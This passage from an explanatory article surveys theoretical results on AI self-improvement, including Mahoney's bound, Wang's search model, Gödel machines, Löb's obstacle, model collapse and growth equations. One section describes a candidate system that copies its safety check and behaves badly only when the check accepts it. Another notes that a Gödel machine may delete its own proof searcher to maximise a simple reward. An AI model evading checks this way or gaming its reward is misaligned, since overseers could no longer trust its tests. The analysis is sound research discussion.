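The bound also limits how many facts the system can learn beyond those it could calculate from what it had at the start. In the example with 5,000 bits, a billion rewrites can add at most about 230 bits, enough to record the answers to 230 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The system couldn't learn even that many results of new coin flips, because the added bits come from the version number and the loop, neither of which depends on how the coins fell. If knowledge means facts that the system can't calculate from its starting state, Yampolskiy was right that a closed system could gain very little of it.

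However, the theorem places no limit on the complexity of the first version. A system could start with a large library in its memory and then receive no more information. It could spend a very long time drawing conclusions from the library, finding faster methods, and testing them on problems with checkable answers. This could make it far more capable while its complexity rose by no more than a few hundred bits.

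## A search model in which "logarithmic" means fast

Mahoney's bound limits what a program can contain after many rewrites, but it does not cover how long it takes to find a rewrite worth keeping. Wang (2018) modelled that search in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*.

### How the system moves

Wang starts with a finite set of programs, each of which can write programs from the same set. The model represents a program only as a list of probabilities, one for each member of the set it might write, that add up to 1. A score function ranks the programs, and a lower score is better.

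The system holds one program at a time. That program writes a candidate at random, according to its probabilities. If the candidate has a lower score, it replaces the current program. Otherwise the current program stays and writes another. Each attempt, successful or not, counts as one draw. The probabilities depend only on the current program, not on earlier draws, so the process is a Markov chain. Wang says a real system should be able to use its history, but leaves this out for simplicity.

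The score measures how well a program leads to good programs, which may differ from how useful it is. Usefulness is used only to choose the target, the single best program. A program's score is the average number of draws needed to get from it to the target. Every replacement therefore brings the system closer to the target, which captures "getting better at getting better" more directly than Mahoney's definition does. Oddly, the target scores 0 whatever it would write, so the best program need not be good at writing programs.

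### The four-program example

Wang illustrates the model with four programs and makes p₁ the target. Each row gives the probabilities that one program writes each of the four, including itself.

| Current program | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| p₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p₄ | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |

The ranking runs from p₁ (best) to p₄ (worst). In one possible run, the system starts with p₃, which writes p₄. Because p₄ is worse, p₃ stays. Next, p₃ writes p₂, which replaces it, and p₂ then writes p₁. The run takes three draws.

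The averages follow from the fact that something with probability q on each attempt takes 1/q attempts on average.

- From p₂, only p₁ is an improvement, and it comes up with probability 0.75. The average is 1/0.75 = 4/3, or about 1.33 draws.
- From p₃, half of all draws produce p₃ or p₄ and change nothing. A quarter produce p₁, and a quarter produce p₂, which needs another 4/3 draws. If E is the average from p₃, then E = 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5 × E. So 0.5 × E = 4/3, and E = 8/3, or about 2.67 draws.
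- From p₄, the system can't reach p₁ directly. It takes 1/0.58 ≈ 1.72 draws to get p₂, and then 1.33 more, which makes about 3.06.

If p₃ kept drawing until it produced p₁, it would need four draws on average. Switching to p₂ if it comes up first cuts that average by a third, because p₂ is three times as likely as p₃ to write p₁.

### Deriving a consistent score

The scores seem to be defined circularly, because they are supposed to equal the average number of draws, but that average depends on which replacements the system accepts, which depends on the scores. Wang calls a score function consistent if, when the system uses it to decide which replacements to accept, any program with a worse score than another also needs more draws on average.

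Some score functions fail this test. Suppose we rank p₃ ahead of p₂. The system would not move from p₃ to p₂, so p₃ would need four draws. It would move from p₂ to p₃ whenever it could, so p₂ would need 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 draws. p₃ ranks higher but takes twice as long as p₂, and both are slower than before.

Wang avoids the circularity by working outwards from the target. The target's score is 0, and every other score starts at infinity. At first the system can move only to p₁, so the averages are 4/3 from p₂, 4 from p₃ and infinity from p₄. Wang fixes the score of p₂ at 4/3, the lowest of these. Now the system can also move to p₂, which reduces the average from p₃ to 8/3 and from p₄ to 3.06. Wang fixes p₃ next and p₄ last. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, works in much the same way.

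This works only if no program added later could have a lower score than one already fixed, and Wang proves that none can. Suppose program A has the lowest average in some round and B has a higher one. Letting B move to A changes B's average to a weighted mean of its old value and A's score, so B's average can fall towards A's score but never below it. For p₃, the old value of 4 and p₂'s score of 4/3 had equal weight, which gives 8/3. The finished scores therefore equal the average number of draws under the ranking they define.

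*A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, a version of Wang's work posted on a university course wiki, adds an intuition that the consistent score might be optimal and unique, without proof. The intuition is plausible, because under a consistent ranking the system always keeps whichever program has fewer draws to go, and it's hard to see how another rule for accepting candidates could do better.

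### The simulation

The proof shows that a consistent score exists and that a computer can calculate it, but not that the search is fast. Wang tested the speed by simulation.

Wang generated random sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) programs, with ten repeats at each size. In every set, the first program was equally likely to write any member. Each of the others could write only 10 to 100 members, with the number, the members and their probabilities all chosen at random. (The paper doesn't explain how this worked in sets of fewer than ten.) Wang then calculated the average number of draws the system would need to get from the first program to the best one.

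Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of draws, so the search time grew with the logarithm of the number of programs. Trying every program in turn would take twice as long after each doubling. A straight line through Wang's results had an R² of 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

That fit doesn't establish the exact formula. Over the same twenty sizes, a quantity that grew as the logarithm to the power of 1.5 would also fit a straight line with an R² of about 0.98. For one that grew as the square root of the number of programs, the R² would be only about 0.62. The simulation is therefore good evidence that search time grows very slowly, but only for sets like these and only up to about a million programs.

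Wang also ran the search 100 times on one of the largest sets, and all 100 runs reached the best program. Until some runs began to reach it, the rank of the current program improved exponentially, shrinking by about the same factor with each draw.

### Where the logarithm comes from

*Pure adaptive search for finite global optimization* (Zabinsky, Wood and colleagues, 1995) had already proved a similar result for a simpler search, which always draws at random from the candidates better than the current one. If K candidates all differ in quality and are equally likely to come up, the average number of draws needed to find the best is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. Each term is the probability that the search visits a particular candidate. It visits the tenth-best, for example, only if that one comes up before any of the nine better ones, which has a probability of 1/10. The sum is at most 1 + ln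 K, and for 2²⁰ candidates it is about 14.4.

The searcher in this model must draw only from better candidates, which is usually impossible without already knowing which ones they are. Zabinsky and colleagues call this version inefficient to implement. They also show that it visits the same kind of sequence as the successive records in an ordinary random search. An ordinary search through a million candidates therefore also improves only about 14 times on its way to the best one, but it needs about a million draws because most draws bring no improvement.

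Wang's figure includes the failed draws, so those waits must be short, probably because of how Wang generated the sets. Each program can write 55 others on average, so about 55 programs can write the target. About 3,025 can write one of those 55, and about 166,000 can write one of those 3,025. One more step would cover over nine million programs, far more than the largest set contains. Nearly every program is therefore within about four rewrites of the target, and the score shows which rewrites to keep. Each rewrite may take dozens of draws, but that number depends on how many others a program can write, not on the size of the set.

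In other sets the search can be slow. Suppose the programs stand in a line with the target at one end, and each can write only its two neighbours, with equal probability. A consistent score still exists, since a program further from the target needs more draws to reach it. But the system needs two draws on average to move one place, so crossing a line of 2²⁰ programs takes about 2.1 million draws.

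Real program-writing probably falls between these cases. A program's successors usually resemble it, as neighbours in the line do, though an occasional large rewrite might be a shortcut. Wang's random probabilities don't represent either tendency, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how many attempts a real self-improver would need.

### Two meanings of "logarithmic"

"Logarithmic" means slow in Mahoney's theorem but fast in Wang's simulation, because the logarithm limits the gain from a given number of steps in the theorem and describes the number of steps needed for a given result in the simulation. Under Mahoney's theorem, the complexity of a program can have risen by only about 20 bits plus a constant after a million rewrites. In a simulation like Wang's, a search that halved the rank of its current program with every draw would go from about last place among a million candidates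 to first in 20 draws. Wang's search needs some constant multiple of the logarithm, which may be more than 20 draws.

The second kind of logarithm is remarkable when the candidates are programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, far more than anyone could try, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 1,000. If Wang's relationship held for such sets, the number of draws would grow only in proportion to program length.

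Both results can be true of the same system. Given a list of 2²⁰ programs, 20 bits are enough to identify the best one, so a system that finds it need not become much more complex. The number of bits doesn't determine how long the search takes.

A fast rise through the ranking may not mean a fast rise in ability. The improvement from millionth place to first could be huge or trivial, depending on how much the programs differ in performance, which Wang's model doesn't specify. Wang wrote on the course wiki that the result supports the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but the support is weak because an explosion requires large gains in ability as well as a short search.

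### The cost of the score

Wang's search is short partly because most of the computation happens before it starts. Calculating the scores requires knowing which program is the target and how likely every program is to write every other. Wang acknowledges that this calculation takes longer than trying every program to find the best. It takes on the order of n log n + m operations, where n is the number of programs and m is the number of possible rewrites. For the largest sets, which contain a million programs, that is about 80 million operations, ignoring constant factors.

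A practical system would need a score it could compute for one program without processing all the others. Wang suggested giving each program some design tasks with checkable results, or having programs reason about their own future behaviour, including future rewrites. These scores might be noisy, biased or inconsistent, and the 2018 paper leaves open how the search would behave with such scores.

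In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tried a score of this kind on coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and, here, edit their own code. They score an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants have passed. If an agent passes 4 tests out of 10 and its two children pass 7 each, its score is 18/30, or 0.6. An agent that passes 6 but whose two children pass 3 each scores 12/30, or 0.4, although it did better on its own tests.

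They then checked how well different scores predicted the best result that any of an agent's descendants achieved. Two earlier systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, favour agents with good test results of their own. On 60 software-repair tasks, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.29 for those systems' scores and 0.78 for the new score. On a second set of coding problems, they were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.63. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the new score's lead on the repair tasks was much smaller, with correlations of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.51.

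These results support Wang's decision in 2018 to separate a program's usefulness from its ability to lead to better programs. But the new score becomes informative only after an agent's descendants have been tested, so the system has to explore to learn which agents are worth exploring from. The 2018 search had a perfect ranking from the start.

### A finite set of programs

The 2018 model also assumes a finite set, so there is always a best program at which improvement stops. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) instead describes an infinite tree of programs with no upper limit on their complexity. Such a tree may have no best program, and Wang's score would then need a different target, such as the first program to reach a certain standard.

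Whether a finite set is a reasonable assumption depends on what the system can change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers coding agents that can change the software around their AI model (the scaffold) but not the model itself. It finds that improvement levels off if the set of reachable edits stays the same and quality has an upper limit. But that set can grow even when the AI model is fixed. In one example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it make changes it previously couldn't check. Wang's model can represent this only if, before the first draw, the set already includes every program that such a tool would make possible, each with its score.

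## Comparing theorems that reach opposite conclusions

Mahoney's theorem and Wang's simulation don't conflict, because their logarithms describe different quantities. Two other results look harder to reconcile. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) proves that a system that feeds its outputs back into itself grows without bound once it passes a threshold. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that training a model to reproduce its own output does not improve it.

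Two theorems that reach opposite conclusions can both be right, because each depends on its own assumptions. Usually one assumption matters more than the rest, and a reader can find it by checking which steps of the proof fail when each assumption is removed. Mahoney's proof, for example, never uses the condition that the programs improve, but it fails if they use randomness or receive data from outside. The reader can then check whether any real system meets the main assumption.

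### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that share the computer's time. One part works on the task, using any method the designer likes. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself.

The proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into the program. These describe the hardware, the initial code, the cost of computation and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also define utility, the quantity to maximise, such as the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. A rewrite happens in three steps:

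1. The searcher runs programs that build proofs line by line. They can add only axioms, results of inference rules and recorded contents of memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof.
2. One of these programs also proposes a rewrite, which may change any part of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.
3. If the proof ends by establishing that making the rewrite at a certain time has higher utility than carrying on without it, the machine makes the rewrite at that time.

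Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", meaning it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine compares the rewrite with carrying on as before, which includes everything the searcher would find later. If waiting had higher utility, the statement in step 3 would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from true axioms.

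Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 2 and rewrite B to 5, but the searcher needs another 10 hours to find B. Waiting for B earns 10 + 450 = 460 units. If A erases the searcher, making rewrite A earns only 200 units, so the machine should wait. If A leaves the searcher running, making A now and B later earns 20 + 450 = 470 units, so the machine should make A immediately.

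The theorem covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful, so it holds even for a machine that never rewrites itself. Schmidhuber points out that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never find the proof it needs, so it keeps its original method forever. Even when a suitable proof exists, finding it may take too long. His search method is a variant of Levin search, so it can be slower than the best proof-building program by a factor that doubles with each bit of that program's length, reaching about 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits.

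He expects small, urgent rewrites to be easier to justify. In his example, it is 8 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route. This is plausible, but the proof needs axioms about shops and hunger, and the theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, not that they are true. If they put closing time at 9.30, the agent might prove that it should finish another job first, and then arrive after the shops have closed.

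The designer also supplies the utility function, and the machine can change it only if the change scores better under the old one. Schmidhuber notes that if the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher. That rewrite is optimal under the theorem, although it leaves the machine less able to do anything else. The theorem is therefore about utility, and the rewrites it covers make the machine more intelligent only if the utility function and the environment reward intelligence.

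### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs is considering a successor that does the same. Let T be the system of axioms and rules that both use. The machine can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be good. The argument has two premises: the successor will act only if T proves the action is good, and whatever T proves is true. To use this argument, the machine has to prove the second premise within T. For every statement P, T would have to prove "if T proves P, then P".

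Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent formal system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own proofs reach true conclusions. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. If T could prove that implication for every statement P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and so it would prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

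The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. Adding "P is false" to T creates a contradiction only if T proves P, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

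The machine therefore can't approve its successor's future actions merely because proofs in T will support them. This restriction may affect even simple rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it could be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it leads to later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good.

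Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, considered avoiding it by giving each successor a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. A chain of 100 such systems would end after 99 approved successors. Another reply comes from Paul Christiano and others, who showed that a system assigning probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though no program can calculate those probabilities in general.

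*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a more practical reply, requiring only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. A machine can run its successor in a particular simulation and observe its first million steps without relying on any general claim about T. This gives no guarantee about later steps or other situations. A laboratory makes the same compromise when it tests a new model before using it, so self-improvement can happen even though Löb's theorem restricts what can be guaranteed about it.

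Tests have a related limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable check can accept every improvement and reject everything else if the candidates can depend on the check. A candidate could contain a copy of the check, run it on its own code, and then behave badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The check would be wrong in both cases, even if its designer chose exactly the right goal. As with Rice's theorem, a check can still be safe if it is allowed to reject some good candidates. Keeping the check secret also makes it harder for a system to produce a candidate that contains a copy of it.

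### Growth after a threshold

Ando's model, Noise-to-Meaning, is a loop. In each round, an operator combines random noise with the system's current context to produce an output, which Ando calls a "meaning", and the system updates its context with that output. In a language model, the context is the model's input text, and the noise comes from the random choice of words.

Let ‖C‖ be the size of the context and Ω(m) the amount of information in an output m, according to some chosen measure. The growth theorem has two main assumptions:

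- Once ‖C‖ is above a threshold Γ, every output has Ω(m) > Γ.
- Each output enlarges the context by at least δ × Ω(m), where δ is a fixed positive number.

Above the threshold, every round therefore adds more than δ × Γ, and the context grows without bound. If Γ is 10 and δ is 0.1, the context grows by more than 1 each round, or more than 1,000 in a thousand rounds. The proof only has to add up these amounts, because the assumptions already guarantee that the system always has more to add and never has to discard as much as it adds.

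Neither assumption requires the additions to be useful. One of Ando's measures of information is compression gain, the number of bits that a standard compression method saves. A page that repeats the word "paperclip" compresses very well, so it scores highly, while a page of random letters scores much lower. A program that adds a page of "paperclip" to its context every round, followed by a random serial number, can meet the assumptions and grow forever. (Ando also claims that this compression method shortens every non-empty string by at least one bit. No lossless method can do that, because there are fewer short strings than long ones.)

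Ando's theorem doesn't contradict Mahoney's bound. Ando describes the result as unbounded growth in "internal complexity", but the theorem concerns the size of a context, which is different from its algorithmic complexity. Mahoney's bound also doesn't apply if the noise is truly random.

Ando tested the formal model by having Llama-3-8B, a small language model, read its own output for ten rounds. With random word choice, the context grew by about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) a round and reached 218. When Llama always chose the most likely word, the context stopped growing at 9 tokens. The experiment did not measure whether Llama became better at anything. Ando also proves that if the system can keep only a fixed number of recent tokens, the context stays within that number. Real language models have such limits, although a system that saves notes to a disk can postpone reaching them.

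Ando's paper claims to cover the Gödel machine as a special case while assuming less. It does assume less, since the system doesn't have to prove that its changes are useful. But its conclusion is only about size, while the Gödel machine's theorem is about utility.

### Training on one's own output

Suppose a language model writes text and a successor learns to imitate it. If the successor learns perfectly, it assigns the same probabilities as the old model and is no better. In practice it learns from a finite sample, so its probabilities change, but Zenil and colleagues point out that nothing makes the change an improvement.

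Some changes are clearly harmful. If the old model produces a fact once in every 1,000 texts, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a successor that matches the sample exactly will never produce the fact, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output. Researchers call this kind of loss "model collapse".

Zenil and colleagues don't claim that training on synthetic text always causes collapse. In their simplest model, each successor mixes the old distribution with a fixed outside one, which has weight αₜ in round t. The remaining share of the original error is the product of the factors (1 − αₜ). With a constant weight of 10%, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, remains after ten rounds. Whether the error vanishes depends on the total correction over time, so the weight can shrink towards zero without leaving a permanent error. If it is 1/2, then 1/3,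 then 1/4 and so on, the remaining share after n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which vanishes. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains forever.

Zenil and colleagues also use the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a system gets information about the outside world only from its data, processing the data cannot add to that information. Like Mahoney's bound, the inequality does not account for the computation needed to use the data. Zenil and colleagues accept that better search methods can let a system with limited time use more of the same information.

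So the argument depends on the successor being trained only to match its predecessor. Adding a proof checker is enough to change this. If a model proves a theorem correctly in 30% of its attempts, and its successor learns only from the proofs that pass the checker, then every proof the successor learns from is correct. The checker needs no new data about the world. Zenil and colleagues say that RSI needs a process of this general kind, which constructs explicit programs, equations or models and tests them against independent criteria. They call this "symbolic model synthesis", and their definition includes neural networks that do it.

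Their title says that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without such a process. But they write that leading developers already use approaches of this kind, naming Fable and Astra as examples. By their own account, the argument is about a simpler type of system than those the leading companies now build.

The paper's measurements address a separate question, whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs. They compare 26 models' predictions of digit sequences with those of a simple code. An ideal mixture that gave this code 10% of its weight would trail it by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. This is evidence against treating these models as Solomonoff predictors, but it doesn't show what happens when a model trains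 on its own output.

### Revision within a computability class

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as "Is n prime?". Let A be the source of answers that a self-improving system can consult, which might be nothing or an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. C(A) is the class of questions that a program with access to A can answer correctly for every n. Lu's theorem is that if the system revises itself using only A, every revised version that gives an answer for every n still answers a question in C(A), even if the system also revises its method of revision.

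As in Mahoney's proof, a fixed program can start from version 1, repeat the revisions and run the result. Every step uses only A, so the fixed program needs only A. A finite set of training data doesn't change the class, because a programmer could have written it into the program at the start.

The condition that a version always gives a final answer matters. A system can guess "this program never halts" and change its guess if the program halts. It will eventually be right about every program, even though no program can solve the halting problem. But someone who sees the guess "never halts" can't tell whether it is final.

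For ordinary computers, this is close to the theorem that Bringsjord used against Chalmers. The same reply applies, because the class puts no limit on time or memory. Lu states that the result does not limit the rate of self-improvement or the amount of practical improvement.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues start from von Neumann's idea that automata degenerate below a critical size. They conjecture that self-improving systems have a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself.

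They build such a program from Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, the theorem guarantees a program ω that computes the same function as f(ω). Zhang and colleagues let f simulate a program for a limited number of steps, evaluate the simulation and modify the program's code based on the result. They describe ω as a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself. But the theorem guarantees that ω and its modified version produce the same outputs, so the modification could change only speed or memory use. The paper needs a program that prints its own modified version, as one of its later definitions states, and a standard variant of Kleene's theorem provides one.

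The paper then claims that such a program can turn itself into any other program. The proof uses a modifier that goes through all possible strings and an evaluator that accepts everything. But under the paper's definitions, each program's own modifier and evaluator determine its successor, and a modifier that returns the code unchanged never produces a different program. The proof therefore shows only that some choice of modifier can reach any given program, whether that program is better or worse.

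The case for a threshold depends on another theorem, which assumes that a system can compute and make any edit to any part of its own code, and that nobody gives it a copy of that code. To edit one part and leave the rest unchanged, the system must be able to reproduce the rest. A finite string can't contain a complete literal copy of itself and anything else, so the system must store a description from which it can rebuild the whole. The counting program copies itself this way.

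Few real systems need to meet these assumptions. A coding agent can open its own source files, which violates the assumption that nothing supplies the code but doesn't make the agent worse at editing it. A system can also improve without being able to edit all its code. If it can change 90%, the useful changes may all lie in that part. The theorem shows what complete, self-contained self-modification requires. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the step from this result to sustained improvement remains a conjecture.

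They also survey experiments on current language models and conclude that these have only "quasi-introspection". The models can partly predict their own behaviour, but there is no established evidence that they can read and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lacking this ability would matter for a model that had to redesign itself from memory, but a model that helps engineers write training software for its successor doesn't need to know its own weights.

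### Schaul's three conditions

Three conditions from Tom Schaul's *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) are useful for comparing these results. Schaul, of Google DeepMind, argued that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if its feedback is informative and matches what we want it to learn, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity, including memory and computing power.

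A chess program that learns by playing against itself can meet all three conditions. The rules determine who wins, the program can explore many kinds of positions, and its designer can give it a large network and plenty of time. Like AlphaZero, it can go from beginner to expert within Mahoney's bound. This is also consistent with Lu's theorem, because an exhaustive search could in principle have found perfect moves from the start. The program needs no proof that each change helps, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it, but it also lacks a guarantee like the Gödel machine's.

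Now suppose the program ignores the rules about who wins and trains on all its own moves. The feedback condition then no longer holds, and Zenil's argument applies, because the program is only learning to imitate itself. A program that rates its own games would have some feedback, but its ratings might reward the mistakes it tends to make. Chen and colleagues survey 1,250 papers and observe that self-improvement is strongest where formal verifiers supply the feedback and weakest where systems assess themselves, as we would expect from Schaul's condition.

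Lu gives a small example of experience that is too narrow. A learner asks a teacher about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers no, yes and yes. One rule that fits is "yes if exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1". Another is "yes if the third binary digit from the right is 1". The rules disagree about the number 1, so the learner still needs the teacher. The question about 6 added no information, because its answer follows from the other two under every rule that Lu allows. Asking about 1 instead would have identified the rule.

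A learner can be competent in practice before its examples settle every possible answer. In one of Lu's experiments, rare kinds of input made up at most 1% of the data. A statistical test that aimed for an error rate of at most 2% let the learner stop using the teacher in about 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.335%. Under the same limit on training examples, waiting until the examples settled every possible answer let the learner stop in only about 5% of trials.

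Capacity explains much of the difference between the Gödel machine in theory and in practice, since a proof is useless if it takes 10³⁰ times too long to find. Schaul mostly set capacity aside and focused on feedback and experience, so his conditions don't predict how quickly a system with limited computing power would improve.

His paper is also a position paper that doesn't prove a theorem, and "broad enough" is vague, so if a system stalls, someone can always say that its experience wasn't broad enough. Lu avoids this problem by specifying in advance which rules are possible and which questions would distinguish them. But Lu also proves that no program can work out such a set of questions for every possible family of rules, and for an ability as open-ended as scientific research, nobody even has a list of the possible rules.

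## Choosing a growth equation

Mahoney's bound counts versions and Wang's simulation counts draws, so neither gives a date. To predict growth in calendar time, most modellers use a differential equation, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes at each moment. The simplest models treat intelligence as a single number I, despite the lack of an agreed measure, and let its growth depend only on its present level:

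dI/dt = f(I)

The function f represents the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a gain in capability yields when used for self-improvement. The shape of the growth curve depends on how steeply f rises with I, so the choice of f largely determines the conclusion.

### Powers of I

The usual choice is f(I) = I^p. If I starts at 1, there are three cases:

- If p is below 1, I = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)), which is polynomial growth. With p = 1/2, I = (1 + t/2)², and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.
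- If p is exactly 1, I = e^t, which is exponential growth. Every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time.
- If p is above 1, I reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1). With p = 2, I = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1.

Modellers call the last case a finite-time singularity. With p = 2, going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and so on. These times add up to one unit, so infinitely many doublings fit into that unit.

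| Time | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | none |

Curves with p just below and just above 1 can look alike for a long time. At t = 10, I is about 13,800 if p is 0.99 and about 37,600 if p is 1.01. The first curve never becomes infinite, but the second does at t = 100.

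The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The equation would stop fitting before the predicted singularity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before a singularity and bends the curve into an S. An equation with a singularity can still be useful if it fits well over a large range of capabilities.

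Real growth won't follow I^p exactly, but it doesn't have to. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give conditions that need only an upper or lower limit on the growth rate. If I always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with a above 0 and p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)). For example, with a = 0.5 per year, p = 1.5 and I(0) = 1, the latest date is four years away. If the growth rate never exceeds a fixed multiple of (1 + I)^p, with p at most 1, there is no finite-time singularity. (They also give a formula for systems that start below the level at which the lower limit applies, but as printed it produces a negative time.)

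Jafari and colleagues also say that limits on power, cooling and bandwidth can be enough to rule out runaway growth, but their theorem also assumes that the gain from each unit of processing rises no faster than roughly in proportion to I. Without that assumption, a power cap does not rule out a singularity in this model. If a data centre's power is constant but better software gets more out of it, so that growth is still I², the singularity still comes at t = 1.

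### Slow growth by assumption

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three positions on these returns. Yudkowsky labels them with k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

A k below 1 produces an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that invests work w in itself therefore gets a return of log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), the second is 6.915, and later ones are almost the same.

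A k slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of intelligent agents that reinvest their gains, and for decades it has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, replacing brains with silicon may raise the growth rate but gives no reason to expect a different pattern of growth.

A k well above 1 produces an "intelligence explosion". The argument for such a high k is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People also couldn't use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

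The first argument implies slow growth because it assumes logarithmic returns. Much of the dispute is therefore about that assumption, which comes close to denying Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

In a toy model, an AI system does research at a rate equal to its intelligence I, which depends on R, the total research done so far.

| Intelligence from research | Growth of intelligence over time |
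|---|---|
| I = ln R | roughly logarithmic |
| I = √R | linear |
| I = R^(2/3) | quadratic |
| I = R | exponential |
| I = R² | finite-time singularity |

In the logarithmic case, I is only about 16.6 after a million units of time and reaches 30 after about 370 billion. Even with the much better returns of I = R^(2/3), growth is slower than exponential. Someone who expects any diminishing returns might conclude that an explosion is very unlikely.

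But I = R, which assumes that every discovery adds the same amount to I, isn't a natural upper limit. If every discovery makes the system 10% more intelligent, then I = 1.1^R, and a system that starts at I = 1 reaches infinity at about t = 10.5. New methods in computing often improve efficiency by some percentage, so this assumption is at least as natural as the first, though we can't determine from the equations which is right.

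### The same growth on another scale

If intelligence I follows dI/dt = e^(−I) and starts at 0, then I = ln(1 + t), so growth is logarithmic. Intelligence reaches 1 at t = 1.7, but it doesn't reach 10 until t is about 22,000.

We can also measure the same system with J = e^I. J is higher whenever I is higher, so both scales rank systems in the same order. But J = 1 + t, which grows linearly, and a third scale, e^J, grows exponentially. If our measure only ranks systems, without showing how much more intelligent one is than another, we have no basis for choosing one of these curves as the correct one.

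Ord points out that chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are based on the logarithm of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a player's Elo rating rises at a steady rate, their odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same therefore grow exponentially.

Measures of current AI differ in the same way. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results in its Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score was 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since late 2024 the score has risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year. METR, which evaluates AI systems, instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with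 50% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about six times while the index gained 24 points, or about 4 points per doubling. So the same models seem to improve linearly on the index and exponentially on time horizon.

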